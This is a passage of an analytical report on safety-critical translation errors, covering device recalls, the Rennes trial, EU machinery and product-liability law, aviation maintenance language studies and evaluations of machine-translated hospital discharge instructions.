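Medtronic had already stopped selling the pump in June 2021. The FDA's *Recalls Related to the HVAD System* cites a higher risk of neurological problems and death, and a risk that the pump would stop and fail to restart. The agency put that action in Class I, along with later recalls over defective welds and batteries, because a pump that stops can kill a patient who has done everything right. The translation errors received a lower class, although they involved the same device and patients. This makes sense if the errors were minor or if trained staff could be expected to correct them, since a faulty sentence does harm only if somebody follows it.

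Fertility clinics freeze embryos and thaw them before transfer to the womb. One thawing step leaves the embryo in the air for five seconds, but the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall LifeGlobal Fast Freeze Thawing Kit* (2022) shows that the Spanish instructions gave the time as five minutes. CooperSurgical warned its customers that this could reduce the embryo's chance of survival. An experienced embryologist would probably notice the mistake, but someone new to the kit might not. If an embryo died, the clinic could easily attribute this to bad luck, because some embryos do not survive thawing anyway. The loss would also be hard to classify as an injury, since the patient's own health might be unaffected.

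The Estonian instructions for Prismaflex filters contained contradictory information about the minimum patient weight for each filter, so readers had a better chance of noticing the error. The filters clean the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. They have weight limits because some of the patient's blood is outside the body during treatment, which is dangerous for small children, who have little to spare. Baxter's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2022) gives the correct limits as 8 kg for the smallest filter, 11 kg for two others and 30 kg for the remaining six. Baxter warned that the contradictory information could lead to excessive treatment or blood loss in patients of very low weight.

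Baxter also listed a second hazard. A user who recognized the contradiction might delay treatment while seeking clarification. In the simple chain from error to harm, an error that somebody catches does no damage. For a patient in intensive care, the time spent resolving it can be harmful too, although usually much less so than following the wrong instruction. A full calculation needs a separate term for this:

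risk = risk from errors that nobody catches + P(error) × P(someone catches it) × P(the delay does harm) × severity of that harm

Stating a warning twice in the source text can make a translation error easier to notice. *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ+ Technology*, part of Tandem Diabetes Care's English safety information, tells users never to fill the tubing while the infusion set is connected, and then tells them always to make sure that it is disconnected. If a translation reverses only one of these instructions, the two will contradict each other, and an attentive reader may stop and ask.

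Recall figures can greatly overstate how many people an error could reach. Baxter printed 27 languages in a single booklet, so every set with that booklet contained the Estonian mistake, wherever Baxter sold it. RegDataLab's *Z-0085-2023 Class II Ongoing* (2022), a copy of the FDA's entry for the smallest filter, lists 29,764 sets distributed throughout the United States, where hardly any nurses would have used the Estonian pages. Health Canada's *Prismaflex Sets* covers the same error. Only low-weight patients whose caregivers relied on the Estonian text were at risk, and there may have been very few of them.

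One recall is a borderline case of mistranslation, because the display would have misled users even if every word had been correct. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall t:slim X2 insulin pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), Tandem's phone app had trouble connecting to the pump and displayed graphics incorrectly for some users in Israel whose phones were set to Hebrew, which runs from right to left. These faults could lead users to take too much or too little insulin. A bilingual reviewer who saw only a list of translated phrases would have missed them, so someone also has to test the finished product in each language.

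None of these five recalls is in Class I, the highest class. However, translation errors are hard to find in the FDA's database, so some Class I recalls may have been missed. The agency attributed the Czech errors to "process change control", the Spanish error to "error in labeling" and the Finnish and Turkish errors to "labeling design". A search under any one of these causes would miss the others and return many recalls unrelated to translation.

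The same problem affects wider studies of labeling. *Frequency of safety signals from scientific reports, manufactures, registers, and other sources* examined official safety notices about 30 hip and knee implants. Of the 17 notices left after removing duplicates, 8 concerned a wrong label. This category does not separate translation errors from other mistakes, such as a label that gives the wrong size or belongs to another product. It also would not include the German knee implants, because their English label was correct.

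It is also unclear from the recall entries whether a person or a machine produced the faulty translations. Nobody publishes the number of device manuals translated each year, so a recall rate can't be calculated. The recalls show that dangerous errors can pass a regulated manufacturer's checks, but they can't be used to compare human translators with software.

### The drug trial in Rennes

Deciding whether a translation error caused an accident is even harder when the documents contained many errors and the accident had other possible causes. In January 2016, volunteers in the French city of Rennes took BIA 10-2474, an experimental drug developed by the company Bial. One died and four suffered severe brain injuries. Ottmann and Canfora include the trial among accidents due to translation errors. They write that the doses were too high and that one of the causes could be traced to the investigator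 brochure, which summarises the existing evidence about a drug for the doctors running a trial.

Their evidence is a passage from a report by a committee of the French medicines regulator, ANSM. The committee found incorrect translations and copying errors in the brochure, especially in tables and figures. It wrote that these errors caused "ambiguity and comprehension difficulties" in several places, including important information. It said this deserved attention because the brochure is a standard reference during drug development.

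The passage shows that the brochure was defective, but it does not attribute the death or the injuries to the defects. To show that a translation error caused the accident, an investigator would have to find a specific error, such as one about a dose or a sign of toxicity in animals. The investigator would also have to show that the people who planned or approved the trial relied on that error, and that they would have chosen a lower dose or stopped the trial if the text had been correct.

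A weaker connection is possible. A reviewer may overlook a warning in a confusing document that would have stood out in a clear one, even if no single mistranslated word is to blame. But that would also need evidence, such as a reviewer's notes or testimony, and the quoted passage contains none. The passage also groups translation errors with copying errors. A number typed into the wrong column is dangerous, but a better translator would not necessarily have prevented the mistake.

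The knee implant case meets a much stricter standard of causation. The misreading explains why the boxes were on the wrong shelf, which in turn explains why the surgeons left out the cement. The series ended with the correct German label. Other people could have caught the mistake, so it was not the only cause, but without it there is no obvious reason why 47 consecutive patients would have received the wrong version. There was a fatal accident in the Rennes drug trial, and its documents contained translation errors, but no link between the two has been demonstrated.

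### Learning from near misses

Ottmann and Canfora borrow their method for collecting and investigating near misses from occupational safety. They recommend it only for safety-critical texts, because it is slow and expensive.

The work begins with a critical incident reporting system, a database in which translators, revisers, project managers and clients record dangerous errors in both source texts and translations. The most instructive reports concern errors that got past the check designed to catch them and were found elsewhere, for instance when a client happened to notice one before publication. The company then ranks the incidents by the harm they could have done, looks for their causes, and tells everyone involved what it will change. It has to act quickly, because people stop reporting errors if nothing happens.

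People also stop reporting errors if it gets them into trouble. Ottmann and Canfora follow Reason in treating an error as a symptom of a gap in the whole process. They distinguish errors, which are unintentional, from violations, in which someone knowingly breaks a rule. Misreading a dose is an error and skipping a compulsory check is a violation, and the two need different remedies. Ottmann and Canfora want people who admit to either to go unpunished. That may be hard to promise freelance translators, because a client can drop them without giving a reason.

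To find causes, they adapt the London Protocol, a procedure for investigating incidents in hospitals. It focuses on the conditions in which people work. For a translation, these include a client who gives unclear instructions or too little time, a company with too few staff or unreliable software, and a translator who is ill or lacks the right training. The investigator keeps asking "why?" until reaching a step in the process that somebody can change.

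For example, a translator may have missed the "not" in the pump warning because the project manager assigned the job late and left too little time. If the assignment procedure is too cumbersome, the company should simplify it. If the manager did not know how to use it, the company should provide training. If the error came from a 99% match that nobody checked because checking it was unpaid, training would not help, and the client and the translation company need a new agreement on payment.

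For the knee implants, the questions quickly lead to causes outside the hospital. The surgeons left out the cement because the boxes were on the cementless shelf. The boxes were there because staff had misread an English label, which they had to interpret themselves because the packaging had no German one. The manufacturer could leave out a German label because the law did not specifically require it. If the hospital had only reprimanded the people who stacked the shelf, the next shipment would have been just as easy to misread.

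The method is also limited because a translation company's reporting system can record only the texts that pass through it. No translation company had handled the label on the box in this case, so the hospital or the manufacturer would have needed its own reporting system. The same applies when a nurse uses a phone app or a relative interprets a leaflet.

### Heinrich's pyramid

Heinrich argued that minor and serious accidents have the same causes and occur in a fixed ratio. His best-known figures are 300 accidents without injury and 29 with minor injuries for every one with a major injury, which safety specialists usually draw as a pyramid. Ottmann and Canfora see a comparable pattern in the database of translation accidents they compiled for a 2018 study.

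The fixed ratio is the easiest part to dispute. Ottmann and Canfora cite a large study by the safety researcher Frank Bird, published in 1974, as confirming Heinrich's findings. But Bird's well-known ratio has about 10 minor injuries for each serious one, while Heinrich's has 29. There is no reason to expect a constant ratio, since a fall from a roof is more likely to be fatal than a fall in a corridor. Similarly, a mistranslated dose of a powerful drug will injure a larger share of the people who follow it than a mistranslated dose of a vitamin.

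With printed texts and labels, the ratio also depends on what we count. In the knee case, one error led to 47 operations based on a wrong assumption, and at least 34 patients needed more surgery. If we count patients, serious outcomes outnumber harmless ones by more than two to one, which inverts the pyramid. Counting errors instead gives a single serious accident, and we can't tell from it how many other misread labels did no harm.

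A pyramid shape is also weak evidence that minor and serious accidents share the same causes. Almost any activity produces more trivial mishaps than deaths, whatever the reasons for each. If most near misses in a company's database come from tired translators, while the rare serious accidents come from unlabeled boxes and late changes to manuals, shorter working hours will reduce the number of near misses without preventing the serious accidents. The FDA attributed the Czech error to "process change control", which suggests a problem in how the company managed changes. Counting translators' slips might never reveal such a problem.

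The collected cases may also give a false picture of how often translation errors cause harm, because some cases are more likely to become public than others. Suppose that 1,000 dangerous translation errors get into print and that 10 of them seriously injure someone. If half of the injuries become public but only one in a hundred of the harmless errors does, a researcher will find 5 injuries and about 10 harmless errors, a ratio of 1 to 2, when the true ratio is 1 to 99. Harmless errors can also be easier to find than harmful ones. Manufacturers have to act when they find a mistake in a manual, even if nobody has followed it, whereas a patient who takes the wrong dose at home may never learn that the translation was wrong.

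Ottmann and Canfora make mistakes in retelling two of the accidents in their database, the knee implants and the Rennes trial. They misidentify which boxes of implants carried the sticker, and they treat translation errors as a cause in the Rennes trial although the passage they quote doesn't support this. Two doubtful entries don't discredit the whole database, but these are among its gravest cases, and the top of a pyramid contains so few cases that reclassifying one or two can change its shape.

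Near-miss reporting can be useful without Heinrich's ratios. A company that discovers its staff repeatedly miss negations in reused sentences has a reason to check those sentences, however many injuries the errors would have caused. But it cannot estimate the number of injured patients by multiplying its near misses by a constant, because the errors in its log were caught before publication and never reached readers.

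## Instructions for machines and aircraft maintenance

European law treats a machine as incomplete without its instructions. If a press reaches a Polish factory with a manual that nobody there can read, the authorities can order the press off the market, as they could if a safety guard were missing. Most civil aviation manuals stay in English, and mechanics around the world work from them. This allows a comparison between an industry that translates nearly everything and one that translates very little.

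### What EU law requires of a translated manual

The Machinery Directive of 2006 covers machines placed on the EU market until 19 January 2027, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) replaces it the next day. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, guidance from the German association of accident insurers, explains that there is no transitional period in which manufacturers can choose between the two.

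| | Machinery Directive | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Official language or languages of the country where the machine is sold or used | A language users easily understand, as each country determines |
| Labels | "Original instructions" or "Translation of the original instructions" | None required |
| Original enclosed with a translation | Yes | Not required |
| Who provides the translation | The manufacturer, its representative, or whoever brings the machine into the language area | The manufacturer; an importer must make sure the instructions come with the machine |
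| Machine translation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Under the Directive, the label "Original instructions" means the manufacturer has verified that language version. A British machine sold in Portugal therefore usually comes with two texts, an English original and a Portuguese translation. If a Portuguese sentence looks odd, an operator who reads some English can check it against the original. The translation company AdHoc Translations describes the new arrangement as instructions in the market language instead of a translation beside the original. Every language version counts equally as the manufacturer's instructions, but readers can no longer see which one the manufacturer checked. Manufacturers can still enclose the original, which would be an inexpensive precaution for a dangerous machine.

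Neither law mentions machine translation in its rules on instructions, so a manufacturer may use software, a translator or both. The rules apply to the resulting text, which under the Regulation must be "clear, understandable and legible". A badly mistranslated manual can meet that standard. For example, the Czech pump guide's instruction to check that the infusion set was connected was clear but mistranslated.

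The European Union requires a machine's instructions to include, among other things, the protective measures that users have to take and directions for adjusting and maintaining the machine safely. If a translation reverses "switch off the saw before you open the guard", the manual no longer contains the required instruction. The EU's general framework for product laws, which the trade magazine tcworld quotes, also makes companies responsible for ensuring that their product information is accurate and complete.

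The Regulation does not require every text to be translated. Warnings on the machine should preferably be symbols. Maintenance instructions for specialists whom the manufacturer sends may be in a single official EU language that the specialists understand. This exception reduces the number of translations that can go wrong, but it means that some of the most dangerous work depends on how well a technician reads a foreign language.

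The language of a manual also depends on the country where the machine is used, and the worker may speak a different one. A Romanian who operates a press in Germany will normally find a German manual beside it. EU rules on work equipment require employers to provide information that workers can understand, but in practice that may mean a colleague's explanation or a translation app. A professionally translated German manual can therefore be machine-translated on the factory floor without the manufacturer knowing.

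The manufacturer is responsible for the instructions, and a company that sells someone else's machine under its own name also counts as a manufacturer. A manufacturer or importer that has reason to believe a machine does not comply with the rules must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must tell the authorities if anyone is in danger. Each country sets its own penalties, which may be criminal for serious infringements. A mistranslation in a brochure can also be an infringement, because sales literature must not contradict the instructions on health and safety.

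### Instructions on a screen

The Regulation also lets manufacturers provide instructions digitally. Users must be able to download, save and print them, and the manufacturer must keep them online for the machine's expected lifetime and for at least ten years. Buyers who request a paper copy when they purchase the machine must receive it free within a month. If members of the public might use the machine, the manufacturer must provide the essential safety information on paper.

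Digital manuals make errors easier to correct, because a manufacturer can replace a mistranslated warning online within hours. But an owner may already have printed the faulty version and hung it beside the machine, so the manufacturer also has to tell owners about the correction. Online text is easy to paste into translation software, which helps readers whose language the manual doesn't include but creates a version that nobody at the manufacturer has seen.

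Heuer-James and Schmeling (2023) pointed out in *New Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that it was still unclear which digital formats were suitable. According to the software company IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the editors of the European Commission's official guide had not yet agreed on its text about digital documentation in November 2026. Manufacturers can still refer to the clarifications on digital instructions that the European Commission (2024) drafted for its guide to the old Directive. IBF Solutions reports that the final version of that guide accepts the Regulation's digital formats.

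Lawmakers may loosen the rules further. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) contains a compromise that negotiators reached in June 2026 on several product laws, including the one on machinery. Its preamble would allow digital-only safety information for products that only professionals use. Buyers could also ask for paper for some time after the purchase. If consumers could foreseeably use a product, its safety information would have to be on paper or on the product.

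### When a wrong warning makes a product defective

The machinery rules apply whether or not anyone gets hurt, but if someone is injured, the manufacturer may also be liable under the EU's product liability directive of 1985. The directive requires a manufacturer to compensate people injured by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not negligent. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given (among other things) how the manufacturer presents it and how people can be expected to use it. Instructions are part of that presentation, so a mechanically sound chainsaw can be legally defective if a translation error in its manual reverses a warning.

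*Caveat Translator* (Byrne, 2007), a survey of the legal consequences of translation errors, reports that German law likewise treats documentation as an integral part of the product. Byrne also presents a 1998 EU resolution as a legal requirement to translate product documentation. Such resolutions are not binding, but Byrne lists several directives that were, covering products such as toys, lifts and gas appliances. Gas appliances needed two sets of translated instructions, one for the installer and one for the user.

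A translation error does not automatically make a product defective. If the manual gives the wrong width for a chainsaw's box, the saw is no less safe. The injured person also has to prove that the defect caused the injury. If the operator never read a mistranslated instruction to open a guard while the blade was turning, the error did not cause the injury.

Instructions that explain how to use a product, such as a chainsaw's manual, also differ from information that is itself sold. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The column should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The court decided that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was unrelated to the newspaper as a physical object.

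Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. For about six weeks after that date, new machines will fall under both the new liability rules and the old Machinery Directive. The new directive expressly lists instructions for assembly, installation, use and maintenance among the factors a court must consider when deciding whether a product is defective.

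It also makes defects easier to prove. A court must presume that a product is defective if the injured person shows that it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. Suppose a worker loses a finger because a Polish manual left out the instruction to switch off a saw before opening the guard. If the worker shows that the Machinery Regulation required that instruction, the court must presume a defect. The manufacturer may still try to rebut the presumption, for example by pointing to a clear warning on the guard itself.

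A court can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. In a translation case, this could include records of which software the manufacturer used and whether anyone corrected its output. Liability does not depend on fault, so the manufacturer cannot avoid it by showing that it hired an excellent translator, and using software does not automatically make it liable. In principle, manufacturers are free to choose the cheapest safe method because they pay for the errors, but in practice they pay only when somebody traces the injury to the translated text.

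The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but courts have not yet settled whether the maker of a translation app is liable when a worker uses it to read a manual and the app drops a "not". The maker could argue that a wrong sentence is only information, since the preamble says that information as such is not a product. An injured worker could reply that software sold for translating has to translate safely.

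### From the manufacturer to the translator

An injured person will usually claim from the manufacturer, which is easier to find than a translator and more likely to have money. The manufacturer can then try to recover its losses from the translation agency, and the agency from the freelancer. Byrne describes two legal routes, breach of contract and negligence. Only the parties to a contract can claim for its breach, but negligence claims are also open to outsiders such as the people who used the machine. To prove negligence, a claimant has to show that the translator owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that they would not have suffered the harm without the breach.

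Byrne relies on *Caparo v Dickman*, a 1990 English case about auditors, for the duty of care. Whether someone who supplies information owes a duty depends partly on whether they know what it is for. A translator who knows that a text will go into a chainsaw manual is in a weaker legal position than one who received it as background reading. Translators cannot protect themselves by failing to ask, because a competent professional would ask. The case is a weak precedent for suing translators, though, because the auditors won. It also concerned investors' financial losses, whereas courts are generally readier to find a duty when someone has been physically injured.

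The law requires translators to use reasonable skill, not to be perfect. Byrne expects a court to be lenient if a general translator gets an obscure engineering term wrong, but stricter if the translator advertised expertise in engineering. Mistakes in ordinary words are also hard to excuse. Translators can limit their risk by keeping notes on difficult passages and by agreeing on a clause that excludes indirect losses. If a €2,000 translation contains an error that leads to a €1 million recall, a manufacturer whose contract entitles it only to a refund recovers 0.2% of its loss. Clauses that limit liability cannot exclude it for death or personal injury.

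Courts have rarely applied these principles to translators. Byrne cites a 1999 review of ten years of American court rulings that found no translator held liable for a bad translation. Byrne's own searches gave similar results. Cases may have ended in private settlements, or clients may have decided that a freelancer was not worth suing.

In 1996, the health and safety institute in Düsseldorf investigated two incidents in which a type of bread maker gave off toxic fumes. The English manual told users to expect steam, but the German translation said smoke. A fault made the machine overheat and produce smoke, and users who had read that this was normal let it fill the room. The institute blamed the manual, and the manufacturer had to recall the machine and pay compensation. Byrne found no sign that anyone sued the translator.

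Byrne argues that the translator breached a duty to both the manufacturer and the users, and attributes their exposure entirely to the translation. This goes too far, because the smoke came from a fault in the appliance. The translation made that fault harder to recognise. Most people unplug a smoking appliance, but the manual described the smoke as normal. An error in a manual can therefore raise the danger from faults unrelated to language, so an assessor should check whether a translation describes a warning sign as normal.

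A translation can also go unchecked when it is unclear whether the client or the agency is responsible for checking it. In the 2000 American elections, some Chinese ballot papers in New York had the Democrat and Republican labels reversed. The translation company said that quality control was the Elections Board's job. The board had one employee who spoke some Chinese. The mistake may have been made in layout rather than translation, but neither party had checked the finished page. The same can happen with a manual if the contract doesn't name the person who approves the printed version.

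Manufacturers can inherit translation errors from the legislation they follow. An EU directive on vehicle emissions required measures against fuel spillage when the filler cap is missing. The German version had *Benzin* (petrol) instead of *Kraftstoff* (fuel), so it appeared to leave out diesel. In 2002 German experts urgently asked for a correction. Byrne points out that a manufacturer following the German text could have designed an unsafe diesel tank, but does not report that any did. Such an error could affect every manufacturer using the same language version, and they would not find it by checking their own manuals.

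The deadliest accident that Byrne connects with technical translation is a 1996 gas explosion in San Juan, Puerto Rico, which killed 33 people and injured more than 80. For a week people had reported smelling gas in an office building, and crews from the local gas company had come several times without finding the leak. The company trained its staff mainly by telling them to read procedures translated into Spanish, and did not test whether they had understood them. American investigators could not establish whether the translations were accurate, but they recommended using trainers who were native speakers of Spanish so that critical information would not be lost in translation.

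Byrne thinks that the investigators leaned towards blaming a language problem, but the training documents were unavailable, and the workers may never have read them. As in the Rennes drug trial, there was an accident and a questionable translation, with no established link between them. A simple test of the staff would have been useful either way, since it would have exposed a bad translation or a failure to read it.

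These cases provide little evidence about injuries. Only in the bread maker case did a mistranslation clearly contribute to people's exposure to danger, and Byrne does not describe how badly it affected them. All of the cases also predate modern machine translation. If a manufacturer translates a manual with software and nobody corrects the result, the manufacturer has no agency or freelancer from whom to recover the cost of an error. It must then rely on its contract with the software company, which may offer very little protection.

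### Language errors in aircraft maintenance

Aircraft are largely outside the Machinery Regulation, and their maintenance manuals are in English. *Improving quality of maintenance through Simplified Technical English* (2015) states that English is a foreign language for 80% of the maintenance staff who use them. Many know little English and are easily confused by complex sentences and words with several meanings. Aviation is a useful comparison because it shows how skilled people manage with untranslated text.

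In the early 2000s, Colin Drury, Jiao Ma and colleagues at the University at Buffalo studied the problem for the US aviation regulator. They collected data from 941 people at 19 maintenance sites in Asia, Latin America, Europe and the United States. They asked how often the participants encountered seven kinds of spoken and written language error, and what caused or revealed the errors. They also tested how well people understood task cards, the sheets that tell a mechanic how to do a job.

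*Language error in aviation maintenance* (2005) gives results for 254 participants at nine sites in Chinese-speaking countries. They reported that four of seven kinds of language error each occurred four or five times a year. If these were separate events, that makes 16 to 20 a year. The figures rely on memory and leave out misunderstandings that nobody recognised, such as when a mechanic misread a card and never found out.

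Across the project, language errors were fairly common, but people caught most of them before they could affect the rest of the maintenance work. The Flight Safety Foundation (2007), an independent safety organisation, summarised the factors that participants thought would prevent errors, including a mechanic's familiarity with the job and a well-designed document. The causes also resembled those of other maintenance mistakes, so the researchers concluded that the usual remedies, such as training and better documents, should work for language errors as well.

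Familiarity can also help a mechanic notice a bad translation, just as an experienced embryologist would probably question the Spanish thawing time. A new employee, or an experienced one working on an unfamiliar aircraft, has to rely on the card.

### Translated cards, glossaries and a bilingual helper

The Buffalo researchers then gave mechanics different kinds of help with English task cards and measured how accurately and how fast they worked through a comprehension test. The aids included:

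- a translation of the card into the mechanic's own language
- a glossary of terms in that language
- a coach who spoke English
- a version of the card in Simplified English, which restricts vocabulary and grammar

In the Chinese-speaking sample of *Language error in aviation maintenance*, only the translation made a statistically significant difference. Mechanics took about 10% less time with a Chinese card than with an English one. Accuracy hardly changed, because mechanics tended to slow down until they reached their usual accuracy.

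This result is reassuring about the English cards if mechanics have enough time. Participants in a test can read a sentence twice, but the same mechanics may not slow down enough when a plane is due to leave in an hour. The difference in speed could then lead to a difference in errors. The experiment does not measure how often this happens.

The other aids may still be useful, even though they had no significant effect. With 254 people divided among several kinds of help, small improvements are hard to detect. A glossary may also help most with rare terms that were not on the cards. A coach can also answer people's questions about the aircraft in front of them, a benefit that a comprehension test barely measures.

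The most important result for machine translation is that the Chinese cards made mechanics faster but not more accurate. If a translation only makes mechanics 10% faster, it has to be almost as reliable as the original to be worth using. Suppose software translates an English card with 50 steps and gets one wrong in a way that sounds plausible. The mechanic saves two minutes but may carry out a wrong step that the English card described correctly. A mechanic who can barely read English has more to gain from a translation, because reading slowly does not help with a sentence they cannot understand.

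It may be safest to use a translated card alongside the English one, as under the old Machinery Directive. The mechanic can read the translation for speed and check the original when a step is unfamiliar or irreversible. This would lose some of the time the translation saves, and it works only if the mechanic reads enough English to notice a contradiction.

### Making the source harder to mistranslate

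The Simplified English in these experiments was an earlier version of ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English, a standard that a European aerospace association maintains. It is a controlled language, a form of English with a limited vocabulary and strict style rules. Its dictionary generally gives each approved word one meaning and one part of speech, and writers can add the technical names they need. Procedures consist of commands, with at most 20 words and normally one instruction per sentence.

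An invented example shows how it works:

> Before replacing the filter, the technician should shut down the pump, bleed off the pressure and make sure the supply valve is closed.

A version following the principles of Simplified Technical English could be:

> 1. Stop the pump.
> 2. Close the supply valve.
> 3. Release the pressure.
> 4. Remove the filter.
> 5. Install a new filter.

The revised wording removes several possible translation errors. "Close the supply valve" has no "not" for a translator or a machine to omit. "Install a new filter" avoids "replace", which could be mistranslated into French as *replacer* ("put back") and lead a mechanic to refit the old filter. "Release" is plainer than "bled off", an idiom that software might translate as a reference to blood. The revision also removes "should be shut down", which could be read as a recommendation.

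The rewriting also exposes a gap in the original, which doesn't specify when to close the valve, so the writer has to ask an engineer. Otherwise, each translator has to guess, and a manual in ten languages may end up with different procedures. Correcting the source once prevents the problem in all ten, which makes controlled language attractive to manufacturers that sell in many countries.

This is safer than using software to simplify a finished text. A technical writer can find out what a sentence is supposed to mean, whereas the language model that Nigatu and colleagues tried sometimes invented details.

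Even in controlled language, a sentence can contain the wrong torque, and a translator can copy 15 as 50. Some prohibitions still need a "not", such as "Do not touch the terminals." A writer can add a positive instruction ("Keep your hands away from the terminals"), as Tandem does in its English pump warning. Short commands can also leave out the reason for a step, which might have helped a reader spot a mistake.

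Simplified English did not significantly help the Chinese-speaking mechanics, although it is meant for readers like them. But they were reading English, not a translation, and a text can be easier to translate without being much easier for a non-native speaker to read. Their results therefore don't show whether controlled language prevents translation errors.

They also do not show how well mechanics would work from a current machine translation, since the Chinese cards date from before neural systems. A manufacturer could find out by adapting the Buffalo test. Comparable groups of mechanics would work from the same card, one group using the English original, one a professional translation and one a machine translation, and the manufacturer would record each group's time and mistakes. Repeating the test with the source rewritten in controlled language would show whether this makes the translations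 safer. The mistakes would matter most, and someone who knows the aircraft would have to judge which ones could hurt people.

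## Machine-translated hospital discharge instructions: error and harm rates

The mechanics in the Buffalo tests knew their trade and could consult the English card. Patients who go home with translated discharge instructions usually have neither advantage. The instructions tell them which medicines to take, when to see a doctor again and which symptoms mean they should return immediately. Doctors often finish writing the instructions shortly before the patient leaves, but a professional translation commonly takes several days, so hospitals are tempted to use machine translation.

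Since 2019, several research groups have used software to translate hospital discharge instructions and asked reviewers how many of the errors could harm a patient. In some tests the reviewers found no dangerous errors, but in another nearly every document contained errors that could affect care. The results differ partly because the studies tested different languages and translation systems, and partly because the researchers counted different things.

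### Early tests of Google Translate

Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, tested whether Google Translate had become safer after Google changed its translation method in 2017. They collected 100 instructions that doctors had typed for emergency patients, deliberately including many with medication changes, and used Google Translate to translate all 647 sentences into Spanish and Chinese. Bilingual translators translated the results back into English. Two clinicians compared these versions with the originals, and a third settled disagreements. The clinicians rated the potential harm of each inaccurate sentence as clinically nonsignificant, clinically significant or life-threatening. The table counts the two higher grades as potentially harmful.

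| | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate sentences | 53 of 647 (8%) | 125 of 647 (19%) |
| Potentially harmful sentences | 15 of 647 (2%) | 50 of 647 (8%) |
| Potentially harmful sentences about medication | 5 of 82 (6%) | 13 of 82 (16%) |

The Chinese translations had more errors than the Spanish ones, and a larger share of those errors was dangerous (40% versus 28%). In both languages, sentences about medication were at least twice as likely to be harmful as the average sentence.

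One instruction was to "hold the kidney medicine" until speaking to the kidney doctor. In American hospitals, holding a medicine means temporarily stopping it. The Spanish translation meant to keep the medicine, and the Chinese translation meant to keep taking it. The clinicians rated both errors as life-threatening. Neither translation sounds odd, so a patient would have little reason to question it.

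Some translation errors came from mistakes in the doctors' English. One doctor typed "low back stain" instead of "low back strain", and Google Translate translated "stain" literally. Someone reading the English would probably guess the intended word, but a patient couldn't guess it from the Spanish or Chinese word for "stain". Of the 44 sentences with spelling or grammar mistakes, 41% were inaccurate in Chinese. Abbreviations also caused errors, such as "ED" (emergency department) being translated as "education department".

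Khoong and colleagues did not test any professional translations, so their figures can't show whether a human would have done better. They also covered only two languages, while *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) covered seven. Taira's team took 20 phrases that their emergency department often gives to patients and showed the translations to 20 native speakers who did not work in health care. Each volunteer explained in English what the translation meant, and the researchers recorded whether it had kept the original meaning.

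| Language | Volunteers | Accurate translations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5 | 94% | 87–98% |
| Tagalog | 4 | 90% | 80–96% |
| Korean | 2 | 82.5% | 67–93% |
| Chinese | 3 | 81.7% | 70–91% |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 77.5% | 62–89% |
| Farsi | 2 | 67.5% | 51–81% |
| Armenian | 2 | 55% | 38–71% |

These intervals are probably too narrow. The 40 Armenian judgments cover only 20 translations, each judged by two people, so a translation that both rejected counted twice. Even so, the gap between Spanish and Armenian is too wide to be due to chance.

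Some of the errors would have been obvious to any patient. In Armenian, advice to take ibuprofen for pain became permission to take an anti-tank missile. Absurd errors can still be dangerous. In Chinese, an instruction to stop taking the blood thinner Coumadin because its level was too high became a warning about soybeans. Patients might dismiss that as nonsense and keep taking a drug that can cause internal bleeding, because the translation omits the instruction to stop taking it.

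### The Seattle study

The most detailed comparison of machine and professional translation comes from a children's hospital in Seattle. To choose a system for *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) compared a neural translation system, Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, with a large language model on two sets of instructions per language. The hospital's language staff preferred the neural system, as did its informatics leaders, who feared that a language model would invent text.

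They then tried to adapt the system to the hospital by giving it professionally translated leaflets: 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. Only the Vietnamese output improved, so they used the adapted version for Vietnamese and the standard one for the rest. Microsoft did not offer adaptation for Somali.

The researchers tested 34 real sets of instructions from 2023 and 2024, between 76 and 1,177 words long. Most consisted of the hospital's standard templates. The researchers divided them into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. For each language, two professional translators shared the scoring without knowing which versions came from the software. The same translator always scored both versions of an instruction. They graded fluency, adequacy, meaning and the severity of errors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Pediatricians decided when a translator was unsure of the clinical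 effect.

| Severity score | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harms the patient | A reminder to check the position of a feeding tube referred to a "test tube" |
| 2 | Impairs care | "Changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry" |
| 3 | Delays care | Limping, a reason to call the cardiologist, became unintelligible |
| 4 | Unclear effect on care | "Lethargy" became "excessive sleeping" |
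| 5 | No effect on care | "On-call" disappeared from an instruction to phone the on-call doctor |

Martos and colleagues called an error clinically impactful if it scored 1, 2 or 3, however easy it was to notice. "Changes in poetry", which scored 1, is an obvious mistake that most patients would ignore or ask about. Another error that scored 1 was harder for a parent to detect, because the translation of a plan for worsening symptoms omitted the instruction to take rescue medication.

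The table shows how many sections, and how many whole sets of instructions, contained at least one clinically impactful error.

| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10 (7%) | 10 (7%) | 8 (24%) | 4 (12%) |
| Vietnamese | 60 (41%) | 20 (14%) | 28 (82%) | 13 (38%) |
| Chinese | 77 (52%) | 29 (20%) | 30 (88%) | 20 (59%) |
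| Somali | 136 (92%) | 19 (13%) | 33 (97%) | 11 (32%) |

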